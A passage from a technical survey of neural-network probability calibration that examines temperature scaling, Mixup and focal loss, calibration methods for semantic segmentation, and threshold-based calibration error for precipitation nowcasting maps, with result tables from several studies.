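| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 6.97 | 6.38 | 2.98 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
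| SVHN | 0% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 25% | 1.84 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

Taken at face value, the tables support the theorem. The ordinary network's error rises steeply with overlap, scaling barely helps, and Mixup does much better. Mixup's higher accuracy explains part of its lead on the two CIFAR sets, but on SVHN the ordinary network was more accurate and still had a far higher NLL than Mixup.

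### Why the scaled losses are too high

Eight of the twelve scaled NLL values are higher than $\ln K$, the NLL of a uniform guess. The fitted NLL cannot exceed $\ln K$ on the calibration set, and it should not be much higher on new data of the same kind. A value of 4.30 with two classes, where $\ln K$ is 0.69, therefore suggests that the fit failed.

The image results suggest how it failed. On a very confident mistake, the loss is roughly the gap between the top logit and the true class's logit, so dividing the logits by $T$ divides the loss by about $T$. Scaling lowered the NLL by 8% to 10% in all nine settings, which corresponds to a temperature near 1.1 in each. The networks' losses ranged from 0.76 to 8.78, so they should not all need the same temperature.

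The most likely explanation is that the solver stopped early. Chidambaram and Ge say their implementation follows Guo and colleagues'. Lightning UQ Box's *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.temp_scaling* adapts the code that Guo and colleagues released with their paper, and it has the same small step size and iteration limit as pytorch-ood. A solver that starts at $T = 1$ and takes only a few such steps would end near 1.1 on any overconfident network. Chidambaram and Ge don't report the fitted temperatures, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

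On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, scaling lowered the ECE only from 56.4% to 55.4%. They explain this differently, arguing that lowering such extreme confidences would take a large temperature, which would not be optimal for the NLL. That can't be right in the six image settings where the scaled NLL exceeds $\ln K$, since even an infinite temperature would have given a lower NLL.

The comparison with Mixup is therefore much weaker than it looks. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, the reported gap in NLL is 4.2, but a converged fit would reduce it to at most about 0.5. In the two-class problem with the greatest overlap, a converged fit should reach an NLL of about 0.69, which is lower than that of every Mixup variant. That problem could not have tested the theorem anyway, because with two classes, flattening the probabilities towards $1/K$ moves them towards 1/2, which is nearly correct when the classes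 overlap almost completely.

The proof is unaffected because it assumes the best possible temperature. The experiments still show that ordinary networks trained on noisy labels are extremely overconfident before scaling, and that Mixup prevents much of this overconfidence. But Chidambaram and Ge trained without data augmentation or weight decay until the networks fitted every training label, and their networks were unusually overconfident even without added noise.

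### When Mixup makes calibration harder

Wang, Li and colleagues, in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained four ResNets on each of four image datasets, without Mixup and with three strengths of it, and fitted a temperature to every network. Before scaling, Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60% of the 48 comparisons, but after scaling it had the higher ECE in nearly 82%. The table shows the ECE, in percent, for the largest network, a ResNet-152, with $\lambda$ drawn uniformly.

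| Data | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Mixup, before | Mixup, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.56 | 0.90 | 12.9 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.47 | 0.65 | 11.2 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.7 | 2.42 | 7.55 | 3.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 21.6 | 1.33 | 5.93 | 2.00 |

Some differences after scaling are only about a tenth of a point, too small to mean much for a single network, but the direction is consistent. The main exception is CIFAR-100 with very light mixing, where Mixup had the lower ECE after scaling for all four networks.

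Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the softened labels. They show that Mixup is equivalent to pulling every input and label towards the dataset average and then adding noise that averages to zero. With uniform $\lambda$, the larger weight in each blend averages 3/4. For ten balanced classes, the target for the true class therefore falls from 1 to 0.775 on average, which amounts to heavy label smoothing. This keeps confidence down during training, but a temperature fitted afterwards then improves calibration less. Minderer and colleagues saw the same effect with label smoothing on ImageNet.

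To check this explanation, Wang and colleagues tested variants that keep only part of Mixup. On CIFAR-100, softening the labels without blending the images raised the average ECE after scaling by 1.56 points compared with ordinary training. Blending images only within the same class, which leaves the labels intact, lowered this ECE by 0.69 points but reduced accuracy by 1.1 points, whereas full Mixup raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

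Their remedy keeps the blended images but trains on the original labels. It blends the same two images twice, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and assumes that the network's output blends in the same proportions. The output for the first image is then

$$\hat y_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)\,f(\tilde x_1) - (1-\lambda_1)\,f(\tilde x_2)}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2},$$

where $\tilde x_1$ and $\tilde x_2$ are the two blends and $f$ gives the network's logits. With the two weights at least 1/2 apart and the same step applied in the hidden layers, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 3.4 points over ordinary training, and the ECE after scaling fell by 0.5 points.

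The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues fitted temperatures to both kinds of network, and scaling made a large difference to the Mixup networks too. Chidambaram and Ge reported that scaling hardly changed their Mixup networks, but a temperature stuck near 1 would have that effect on any network with moderate logits. In addition, the theorem concerns the whole probability vector when classes overlap heavily, whereas Wang and colleagues' main results use the ECE on standard benchmarks. The ECE can be zero while the error in the theorem is large, as the interval example shows.

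Mixup may therefore still be worthwhile where classes overlap and the lower-ranked probabilities matter. A fair test would fit both networks' temperatures to convergence and compare their NLL on overlapping classes. On ordinary image benchmarks, a user who plans to fit a temperature has little reason to use Mixup for calibration, though it may be worth using for accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge (2025), in *For Better or for Worse?*, also found that Mixup can make networks more likely to rely on misleading patterns in the training data that vary little from one example to the next.

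### Focal loss as a built-in temperature

Focal loss is another training method that holds confidence down. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the true class becomes more probable:

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 3$, an example whose true class has probability 0.9 counts only a thousandth as much as it would under the NLL, so training does little to enlarge the logits further. Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If 80 of 100 identical training examples are positive, the NLL is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.8, but the focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is lowest at a little over 0.62.

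In *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, Komisarenko and Kull prove that focal loss is equivalent to applying a fixed function that raises the network's confidence, then a proper loss. Training calibrates the function's output on the training data. Users see the network's own probabilities, which are the function's input and are less confident.

With two classes, the function is almost the same as scaling with a temperature below 1, where $1/T \approx 0.95\gamma + 0.85$, and the closest temperature gives probabilities within about 0.001 of the function's. With three classes, the error is larger, up to 8 percentage points at $\gamma = 9$. For the usual values of $\gamma$, the closest temperature is about 0.4 to 0.5. Komisarenko and Kull estimate that networks trained with the NLL typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5, so the two effects roughly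 cancel, and a network trained with focal loss needs a temperature near 1.

Their experiments with a ResNet-50 show the fitted temperature falling as $\gamma$ rises. The row for $\gamma = 0$ is ordinary NLL training.

| γ | T, CIFAR-10 | T, CIFAR-100 | T, Tiny-ImageNet | NLL, CIFAR-10 | NLL, CIFAR-100 | NLL, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 2.21 |
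| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 2.04 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 2.01 |

The NLL values are measured after temperature scaling, so they would be the same in every row if focal loss only changed the temperature. But focal loss improved NLL on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and worsened it on CIFAR-10, where accuracy also fell from 95.0% to 93.1% at $\gamma = 7$. Focal loss therefore also affects what the network learns, and whether this helps depends on the data.

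Komisarenko and Kull also turn the function into a post-hoc correction with two parameters, $\gamma$ and $T$. Compared with a temperature alone, this correction lowered the ECE of networks trained with the NLL from 3.01% to 2.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.57% to 3.66% on Tiny-ImageNet. The NLL changed by at most 0.02.

Focal loss does not remove the problem of overlapping classes. The theorem's assumptions concern only the trained network, so the bound also applies to a network trained with focal loss if it fits every training point with a margin above $\ln K$. Focal loss makes such margins less likely because it puts little weight on examples the network already classifies well.

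## Semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image instead of one class to the whole image. A network for street scenes labels each pixel with a class such as road, car or pedestrian, and a network for brain scans labels each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, as tumour or background. The network computes K logits at every location and the softmax turns them into K probabilities, so each pixel has its own predicted class and confidence. A doctor could use the confidences to decide which parts of a tumour's outline to check by hand.

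Two scores measure how well the predicted regions match the true ones. The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. The Dice score is twice the number of pixels in both regions divided by the sum of the regions' sizes. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so it doesn't change either score.

### Fitting one temperature to every pixel

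The simplest way to calibrate a segmentation network is to treat each pixel as a separate calibration example. If $p_{i,x,k}(T)$ is the tempered probability of class $k$ at pixel $x$ of image $i$, and $y_i(x)$ is the true class there, the fitted temperature is

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\sum_{i}\sum_{x} \log p_{i,x,\,y_i(x)}(T).$$

The same temperature then divides the logits of every pixel in every future image. Data seem plentiful, because one photograph from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 European cities, has about two million pixels. Users don't need all of them, since de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) found in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* that calibration measures settled at about 10,000 random pixels per image.

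Neighbouring pixels are not independent. If a network misplaces the edge of a pavement, it may get 500 adjacent pixels wrong, which is closer to one mistake than to 500. The fitted temperature still approaches the best one as the number of images grows, but the standard error of $1/\sqrt{nV}$ is far too small if $n$ is the number of pixels. The number and variety of images matter more than the number of pixels. Kirscher and colleagues calibrated on 50 images per dataset and found that their calibration measures had largely settled by 25.

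A more serious problem is that most pixels lie inside a large object, such as a road or the sky, where the network is almost always right. Errors are concentrated at the boundaries between objects. Suppose a network separates road from everything else. In the 95% of pixels that are interior, the winning logit leads by 6, and in the 5% at boundaries, it leads by 3.

| | Interior pixels | Boundary pixels |
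|---|---|---|
| Share of all pixels | 95% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 70% |
| Confidence at $T = 1$ | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Best temperature for these pixels alone | 1.13 | 3.54 |
| Confidence at the fitted temperature, 1.32 | 99.0% | 90.7% |

The fitted temperature is close to the one that suits the interior pixels, because there are 19 times as many of them and their logit gap is twice as large. A given difference between confidence and accuracy therefore has 38 times as much weight in the fit there as at the boundary. Scaling lowers the NLL from 0.078 to 0.071, but confidence at the boundary is still about 21 points too high, and the 15-bin ECE rises slightly from 1.50% to 1.55%. As with the two groups in the earlier example, no single temperature suits both kinds of pixel.

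The ECE also obscures calibration errors at boundaries, because it weights each bin by its number of pixels. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) points out that highly confident predictions dominate the ECE, while uncertain ones often occur at tissue boundaries, where they matter clinically. It instead uses the average calibration error, which weights all confidence bins equally. The drawback is that a bin with a handful of pixels then counts as much as one with a million.

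### Training on overlap scores

Many segmentation networks, especially medical ones, train partly on a differentiable version of the Dice score, because a tumour may fill so little of a scan that a network could reach 99% accuracy by ignoring it. The usual version replaces the predicted region with the predicted probabilities. If $p_x$ is the predicted probability of tumour at voxel $x$ and $q_x$ the true probability, then over a large number of voxels it is approximately

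$$D = \frac{2\sum_x p_x q_x}{\sum_x p_x + \sum_x q_x}.$$

The soft Dice score $D$ is not proper. Suppose every voxel in a region has a 60% chance of being tumour. Predicting 0.6 everywhere gives $D = 0.6$, but predicting 1 everywhere gives 0.75. Raising $p_x$ improves the score whenever $q_x$ is greater than $D/2$ and worsens it otherwise, so training pushes each probability towards 1 or 0. A network that maximised $D$ perfectly would give the same confidence to a voxel with a 45% chance of being tumour and one with a 95% chance, and no correction of its outputs could separate them.

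In practice the effect is weaker because most training recipes add cross-entropy to the Dice loss. nnU-Net, a widely used medical segmentation system that Kirscher and colleagues also used, weights the two equally. Networks trained with overlap losses still tend to be overconfident, though not on one of the datasets below.

### Where one temperature helps

Three studies measured ECE before and after fitting a single temperature to all pixels. *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2021) calibrated one network on each of three datasets. *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models* (Wang, Gong and Wang, 2022) calibrated five networks on each of three datasets, and the table shows their averages. Kirscher and colleagues used ensembles of five nnU-Nets and averaged their logits. The studies used different bins and regions of the image, so the values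 can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | COCO, everyday photographs | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | CamVid, street scenes | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | LPBA40, brain scans | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | COCO-164K, everyday photographs | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | ADE20K, scenes in 150 classes | 10.1% | 9.7% |
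| Wang and colleagues | BDD100K, street scenes | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| Kirscher and colleagues | Cityscapes, street scenes | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Kirscher and colleagues | Roads in aerial photographs | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Kirscher and colleagues | BraTS 2024, brain tumours | 34.0% | 0.7% |

Ding and colleagues attribute their results to how similar the images in each dataset are. A single temperature helped most on CamVid, which has only 11 classes and fairly uniform street scenes, and on LPBA40, whose scans they had aligned to a common template. It hardly helped on COCO and ADE20K, which contain many kinds of scene. BDD100K fits this explanation less well, because a single temperature improved calibration on its street scenes by only a sixth.

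On COCO, Ding and colleagues also measured the ECE within two pixels of a boundary, where one temperature lowered it from 24.4% to 15.7%. The ECE over all the labelled objects did not fall, so a temperature high enough to help at the boundaries probably worsened calibration in the objects' interiors by making the network underconfident there.

The brain tumour network has the reverse problem and is underconfident. After a better correction that changes no prediction, its NLL is only 0.007. Every misclassified voxel adds at least $\ln 2$ to the total loss before averaging, so the network must be right on about 99% of voxels. With an ECE of 34%, its average confidence was therefore only about 65%, and the fitted temperature must have been below 1.

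That temperature fixed calibration on the background, which makes up most of each scan, and lowered the NLL from 0.523 to 0.029. It did not improve calibration at the tumour's edge. An ECE that accounts for distance to the true boundary went from 4.6% to 4.8%, and the average calibration error rose from 9.6% to 16.7%. A user who looked only at the standard ECE or the NLL would see an excellent result, although the few uncertain voxels a doctor would want to check were no better calibrated than before.

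### A temperature for every pixel

Local temperature scaling, the method that Ding and colleagues proposed, replaces the single temperature with a map of temperatures. A small convolutional network receives the image and the segmentation network's logits, and returns a positive number $T_i(x)$ for each pixel:

$$p_{i,x} = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(z_i(x)/T_i(x)\bigr)$$

The segmentation network stays frozen while the small network trains on the held-out images, minimising the same sum of NLL over pixels. The small network learns to give higher temperatures where the segmentation network tends to be overconfident. Each pixel's predicted class doesn't change. Kirscher and colleagues report that the small network has 3,507 parameters for 20 classes. The approach can also be applied to any other prediction on a grid, such as a rainfall map.

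Ding and colleagues compared it with one temperature for all images and with one temperature predicted per image. The table shows ECE in percent over all labelled objects and near their boundaries. VoteNet+ is a network that predicts, at each voxel of a brain scan, whether the label from another, already annotated scan is correct.

| Data, network | Region | No scaling | One temperature | One per image | One per pixel |
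|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCN | Objects | 12.44 | 12.53 | 11.92 | 10.04 |
| COCO, FCN | Boundaries | 24.41 | 15.69 | 16.35 | 13.44 |
| CamVid, Tiramisu | Objects | 7.79 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| CamVid, Tiramisu | Boundaries | 22.79 | 12.66 | 12.57 | 11.80 |
| LPBA40, U-Net | Objects | 5.58 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| LPBA40, U-Net | Boundaries | 14.53 | 8.74 | 8.79 | 7.00 |
| LPBA40, VoteNet+ | Objects | 7.26 | 5.07 | 2.77 | 0.71 |
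| LPBA40, VoteNet+ | Boundaries | 12.78 | 9.48 | 4.06 | 4.18 |

Using a separate temperature for each pixel gave the lowest ECE in seven of the eight rows. On CamVid, it beat a single temperature by only 0.05 points over whole objects and 0.9 points at the boundaries. Both gains are small compared with the spread of about 3.5 to 5.5 points between images. The gain was largest for VoteNet+, which also had the most calibration data. Even the best method left an ECE of 4% to 13% near boundaries.

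Better calibration made little difference to the task that used the VoteNet+ probabilities. Ding and colleagues combined labels from several annotated scans, weighting each by its probability of being right. The average Dice score rose from 81.19% without scaling to 81.21% with one temperature and 81.27% with one per voxel. They report an upper bound of 93.71% for what they call the best calibration, which assigns a probability of 1 to every correct prediction and an even split to every wrong one. Computing that bound requires knowing which predictions are right. Most of the gap is due to imperfect discrimination between right and wrong predictions, and rescaling can't close it.

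Later comparisons are less favourable to local temperatures. Wang and colleagues trained the small network that predicts them on 50 to 250 images per dataset. It raised the ECE above the uncorrected level in 13 of 15 combinations of segmentation network and dataset, and they suggest that it needs more data to learn how image features relate to temperature. De Jorge and colleagues found that a single temperature worked best on Cityscapes when the calibration and test images both came from that dataset. Kirscher and colleagues found local temperatures slightly better than a single one on Cityscapes (an ECE of 1.0% against 1.2%) and clearly better on aerial roads (0.2% against 0.9%). On brain tumours, however, the boundary error was almost twice as large with local temperatures (9.0% against 4.8%). They attribute this to the easy background voxels, which dominate the training of the small network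 just as they dominate the fit of a single temperature.

### Softening only the likely mistakes

Wang and colleagues asked which pixels cause the miscalibration. In two networks on ADE20K, the ECE was much higher for incorrectly classified pixels than for correctly classified ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy among the incorrect pixels is zero by definition. Their ECE is therefore their average confidence, while the ECE of the correct pixels is 1 minus their average confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated network that gave every pixel a confidence of 0.8 would have an ECE of 0.8 on its mistakes and 0.2 on the rest. Wang and colleagues also found that, within the bounding boxes of objects, pixels at a boundary were less well calibrated than the others, which is better evidence.

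They also found that larger versions of the same network had higher IoU and higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had found for image classifiers. Averaging a network's results over several resized copies of each image raised the IoU by two points and cut the ECE by about a tenth.

Their method, selective scaling, tries to soften only the mistakes:

1. Run the segmentation network on the calibration images, and mark each pixel as correct or incorrect.
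2. Train a small three-layer network, the selector, to predict that mark from the pixel's class probabilities.
3. On new images, divide the logits by a temperature $T_1 > 1$ wherever the selector predicts a mistake, and leave the other pixels unchanged.

A more accurate selector allows a larger $T_1$. If the selector flagged only mistakes, accuracy among the flagged pixels would be zero and the ideal confidence would be as low as possible. But it also flags some correct pixels, so a moderate temperature is safer. For underconfident networks, a second temperature below 1 can sharpen the predictions for unflagged pixels. Selective scaling is therefore an adaptive temperature with two possible values, chosen for each pixel from the probabilities alone.

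Selective scaling had the lowest ECE in all 15 combinations. The table shows averages over the five networks.

| Data | No scaling | One temperature | One per pixel | Selective scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 10.1% | 9.7% | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| COCO-164K | 15.9% | 15.7% | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| BDD100K | 6.2% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 3.7% |

Selective scaling also came first in 35 tests where the test images differed from the training images, such as street photographs after training on computer-generated streets. But some calibration errors remained very large. Networks trained on ADE20K and tested on COCO-164K had an average ECE of 45% both without scaling and with one temperature, and 32% with selective scaling.

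These comparisons use only the ECE, which is a concern because the method is designed to lower it directly. In an independent test on nine two-class datasets, Viti and Holler (2026), in *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation*, found the calibration of selective scaling unsatisfactory on several of them. They found the same for a single temperature.

### Newer networks, new cities and bad weather

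Segmentation networks are often used in conditions that their training images don't cover. De Jorge and colleagues tested newer designs in such conditions, comparing transformers such as SegFormer and Segmenter, and the convolutional ConvNeXt, with older networks built on ResNets. All were trained on Cityscapes, which contains photographs of European streets in daylight and mostly good weather. The test images came from Cityscapes, Indian roads (IDD), and streets in fog, rain, snow or darkness (ACDC). The table shows the average IoU and ECE, in percent, for four of the networks before any scaling.

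| Network | IoU, Cityscapes | IoU, IDD | IoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 0.65 | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 18.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 20.1 |

The newer networks segmented unfamiliar scenes much better than the ResNet, but their confidence was just as unreliable. In contrast, Minderer and colleagues had found that more robust image classifiers also tended to be better calibrated. Fitting one temperature on Cityscapes images improved calibration on other Cityscapes images, most of all for SegFormer, but brought only marginal relative gains on IDD and ACDC.

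de Jorge and colleagues then tried two ways of varying the temperature. One sorted the calibration images into 16 clusters by their features, gave each cluster its own temperature, and corrected each new image with the temperature of the closest cluster. With calibration images from Cityscapes alone, this gained little, because no cluster resembled a street at night. It worked when the calibration set included images from all three datasets.

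More clusters did not always lower the ECE, even on the calibration images. de Jorge and colleagues prove that lowering the ECE of each group need not lower the combined ECE. Suppose two equally large groups have the same confidence, and the network is underconfident by 10 points on one and overconfident by 10 on the other. The errors cancel, so the combined ECE is zero. If separate temperatures leave both groups overconfident by 5 points, each group's ECE halves, but the combined ECE rises to 5%.

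Local temperature scaling did much better on unfamiliar scenes. Although its small network was trained only on Cityscapes, it lowered the ECE markedly, especially on ACDC, and for some segmentation networks it beat a single temperature fitted to ACDC images. It also ranked ACDC pixels better by confidence, so rejecting the least confident pixels removed more errors. The improvement seems to come from the image itself. De Jorge and colleagues found that the small network did best on Cityscapes when given only the logits, but usually did best on unfamiliar scenes when given both the logits and the image.

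Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no benefit from local temperatures when they moved networks from BDD100K to Cityscapes. That change is much milder than one from daylight to night or snow, and they had only 50 images to train the small network. The two studies suggest that local temperatures are worth trying when conditions may differ sharply and calibration images are plentiful, and that one temperature is the safer default otherwise.

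### Corrections that redraw the segmentation

More flexible corrections such as matrix scaling can change the predicted classes, which can do more damage in segmentation than in classification. Kirscher and colleagues fitted several corrections to the same nnU-Net ensembles by minimizing NLL. The boundary column gives the ECE that accounts for distance to the boundary. The last row is their own method, which fits a separate matrix for each predicted class and constrains it so that the predicted class doesn't change.

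| Correction | Cityscapes: NLL | Dice | Boundary | BraTS: NLL | Dice | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 79.4 | 17.0% | 0.523 | 76.9 | 4.6% |
| One temperature | 0.338 | 79.4 | 7.9% | 0.029 | 76.9 | 4.8% |
| Matrix scaling | 0.404 | 73.4 | 15.6% | 0.008 | 68.4 | 4.3% |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.324 | 70.4 | 9.6% | 0.008 | 67.6 | 4.0% |
| A matrix per predicted class | 0.327 | 79.4 | 9.1% | 0.007 | 76.9 | 3.1% |

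On the brain scans, matrix scaling changed the predicted class of only 0.1% of voxels, but the Dice score fell by 8.5 points because the tumours are so small that a few voxels make up a large part of them. About 75% of the changes turned a correct label into a wrong one, and 19% corrected a wrong one.

Kirscher and colleagues give two reasons for the loss. Flexible corrections overfit a small calibration set, as they do in classification, and minimising the NLL doesn't always give the labels that maximise the Dice score. By the Dice formula above, when the Dice score is 0.77, labelling a voxel as tumour raises the expected score whenever its chance of being tumour exceeds about 0.385. A correction fitted by NLL might give such a voxel a well-calibrated tumour probability of 0.4 and a background probability of 0.6, so the voxel would be labelled background.

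One temperature avoids this problem. Ordinary matrix scaling with the same guarantee reduces to a single temperature, as proved earlier, so Kirscher and colleagues had to let the matrix depend on the predicted class for more flexibility. For the 20 classes of Cityscapes, their method fits about 8,000 parameters to 50 images. It gained little over one temperature there, with a slightly lower NLL but a higher boundary error and an ordinary ECE of 3.8%, against 1.2% for one temperature. On the brain tumours, where one temperature had failed at the edges, their method was better on every measure.

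Adding a constant to all the raw logits changes the output of matrix scaling, as it does for vector scaling. Kirscher and colleagues found that this constant can vary widely from pixel to pixel within a single image. Constraining the matrix so that the constant has no effect lowered the NLL of matrix scaling on Cityscapes from 0.404 to 0.328. Local temperature scaling has the same weakness if its small network receives raw logits. Giving the network log-probabilities instead improved most measures, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the ECE on one dataset.

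### Choosing which pixels to hand over

A hospital may want a network to segment what it can and leave the doubtful pixels to a person. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested whether temperature scaling helps to choose those pixels, using a U-Net that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs. Maganti measured uncertainty in two ways, by running the network 30 times while randomly switching off parts of it, and by running it on six flipped or rotated copies of the photograph. Pixels where the runs disagreed went to the human reviewer.

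The best combination used the rotated copies and set a separate threshold for each image. It handed over a quarter of all pixels and lowered the error rate on the rest by about 80%. Temperature scaling, with fitted temperatures of about 1.19 for the randomised runs and 1.35 for the rotated copies, contributed nothing. Neither of the two sets of ECE figures Maganti gives shows an improvement. In one, the ECE rose from 3.5% to 4.3% and from 3.5% to 3.9%. In the other, it stayed at 3.8% and rose from 3.7% to 3.9%.

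Rescaling the final probabilities could hardly have changed which pixels were chosen, because it doesn't alter how much the runs disagree. The ECE was already low, which left little to correct, and Maganti fitted the temperature on only four photographs. The training loss may also have contributed, because its cross-entropy half counted each vessel pixel four times. On its own, that would raise the log-odds of "vessel" by $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ at every pixel. Correcting this shift requires subtracting a constant from the log-odds, which a temperature can't do because it only multiplies them.

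### Guarantees when pixels depend on each other

The evidence for each method so far has been its performance on test images. Viti and Holler aim to guarantee a small calibration error for networks that separate one class from the background. They recalibrate these networks using histogram binning, with the same number of pixels in each bin.

If the pixels were independent, a standard inequality would bound the chance that the frequency measured in a bin is far from the true one. With millions of pixels the bound would be extremely tight, and wrong. Viti and Holler derive one that allows for dependence. In a simplified form, for small errors $\varepsilon$ and $n$ pixels in the bin, it is roughly

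$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error} \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{n\,\varepsilon^2}{2qR^2}\right).$$

Here $q$ is the variance of a pixel's label, which is at most 1/4, and $R$ adds up how much the label of one pixel influences the others in its image. For independent pixels, $R = 1$. If a bin holds a million pixels, $q = 1/4$ and $R = 30$, the chance that the bin's frequency is off by more than 5 points is at most 0.8%. Because of the dependence, the million pixels are equivalent to only about 1,100 independent ones, but that is still enough for a useful bound. This is why Viti and Holler could get meaningful bounds from as few as 50 images.

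The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because $R$ is unknown. Viti and Holler estimate it by training another network to predict each pixel's label from the labels before it, then measuring how fast the influence of those labels fades with distance. They also assume that, given a pixel's bin, its label doesn't depend on the bins of other pixels, and they acknowledge that this may be too strong. Unlike temperature scaling, binning can change the segmentation, because a bin of probabilities just above 0.5 may have an observed frequency below 0.5.

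On nine datasets, including skin lesions, street scenes and photographs of pets, binning was the only method with a more than 90% probability of keeping the calibration error below 10 percentage points in every bin at once. For the error at a typical pixel, three simpler corrections did about as well as binning on most datasets, while a single temperature did poorly on several. One of the three, logistic scaling, uses a constant as well as a temperature. It also beat a temperature alone on CalArena's two-class problems. In segmentation, the constant can move the boundary of the predicted region.

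## Precipitation forecasts on a grid

Networks that forecast rainfall often produce a map, giving every cell a probability for each of several classes, much as a segmentation network does for pixels. Unlike in segmentation, the classes have a natural order because they are amounts of rain, and each map has a lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is. Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025), in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, tested temperature scaling on such maps and found that it didn't help.

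Nowcasting means forecasting the next few hours in fine detail, here up to four hours ahead. Kurki and colleagues, at the Finnish weather technology company Vaisala, use a proprietary model with 21 million weights. Its inputs are recent radar and satellite images, a conventional numerical forecast, the terrain, the location, the time and the lead time. For each lead time, it produces a separate map of 64 by 64 cells, with probabilities for 12 classes of rainfall from 0.2 mm to more than 10 mm per hour.

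### Why the ordinary ECE misses what users need

Someone who clears roads wants to know the chances of more than 1 mm and more than 10 mm of snow, and can learn little about either from the most likely class. Suppose a model with four classes (under 1 mm, 1 to 5 mm, 5 to 10 mm and over 10 mm) gives each of 100 cells the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and 70 of them get under 1 mm. The ECE is zero whichever classes the other 30 fall in. But the forecast chance of more than 10 mm is 10 points too high if those 30 all get 1 to 5 mm, and 20 points too low if they all get over 10 mm.

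The classwise ECE covers every class but does not account for their order. If the model gives the second class 10 points too much probability, the classwise error is the same whether those points belonged in the third class or the fourth. Both mistakes make the chance of exceeding 5 mm wrong, but the second is worse for the user because it also makes the chance of exceeding 10 mm wrong.

Kurki and colleagues therefore define calibration in terms of thresholds. If $r$ is the rainfall rate and $\hat P(r > R)$ the forecast chance that it exceeds $R$, they require

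$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(r > R \mid \hat P(r>R) = p\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every threshold } R.$$

Of all the cells with an 80% forecast chance of more than 1 mm per hour, 80% should get more than that. Statisticians already knew this idea as threshold calibration, which *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) credits to work from 2021.

### The expected thresholded calibration error

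The expected thresholded calibration error (ETCE) estimates how far a model is from this condition:

1. For every cell $i$ and threshold $R_k$, add up the probabilities of the classes above $R_k$. This gives the forecast chance of exceeding the threshold.
2. For each threshold, sort the cells by that chance into $B$ bins of equal width. Kurki and colleagues use 20.
3. In each bin, compare the average forecast chance, $\mathrm{conf}(b, R_k)$, with the fraction of cells where the rain did exceed the threshold, $\mathrm{acc}(b, R_k)$.
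4. Average the absolute gaps over the bins and the $K$ thresholds:

$$\mathrm{ETCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b,R_k) - \mathrm{conf}(b,R_k)\bigr|, \qquad w_b = \frac{1}{B}.$$

Because most cells are dry, the bin with the lowest chances of rain would determine nearly all of the ordinary ECE. With equally weighted bins, a 20-point error among the few cells with a 90% chance of heavy rain counts as much as a 20-point error among millions of dry ones. As with the average calibration error in segmentation, bins with few cells make the score noisy. Kurki and colleagues had 47,000 test maps, or about 190 million cells, but forecasts of a 90% chance of more than 10 mm per hour may still be scarce.

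A forecast can have an ETCE of zero and still give wrong class probabilities. Resin and colleagues construct a threshold-calibrated forecast over three ordered classes that sometimes gives the middle class a probability of 50% when it occurs only 20% of the time. Those errors cancel out with errors in other forecasts that give the same probability of exceeding the threshold.

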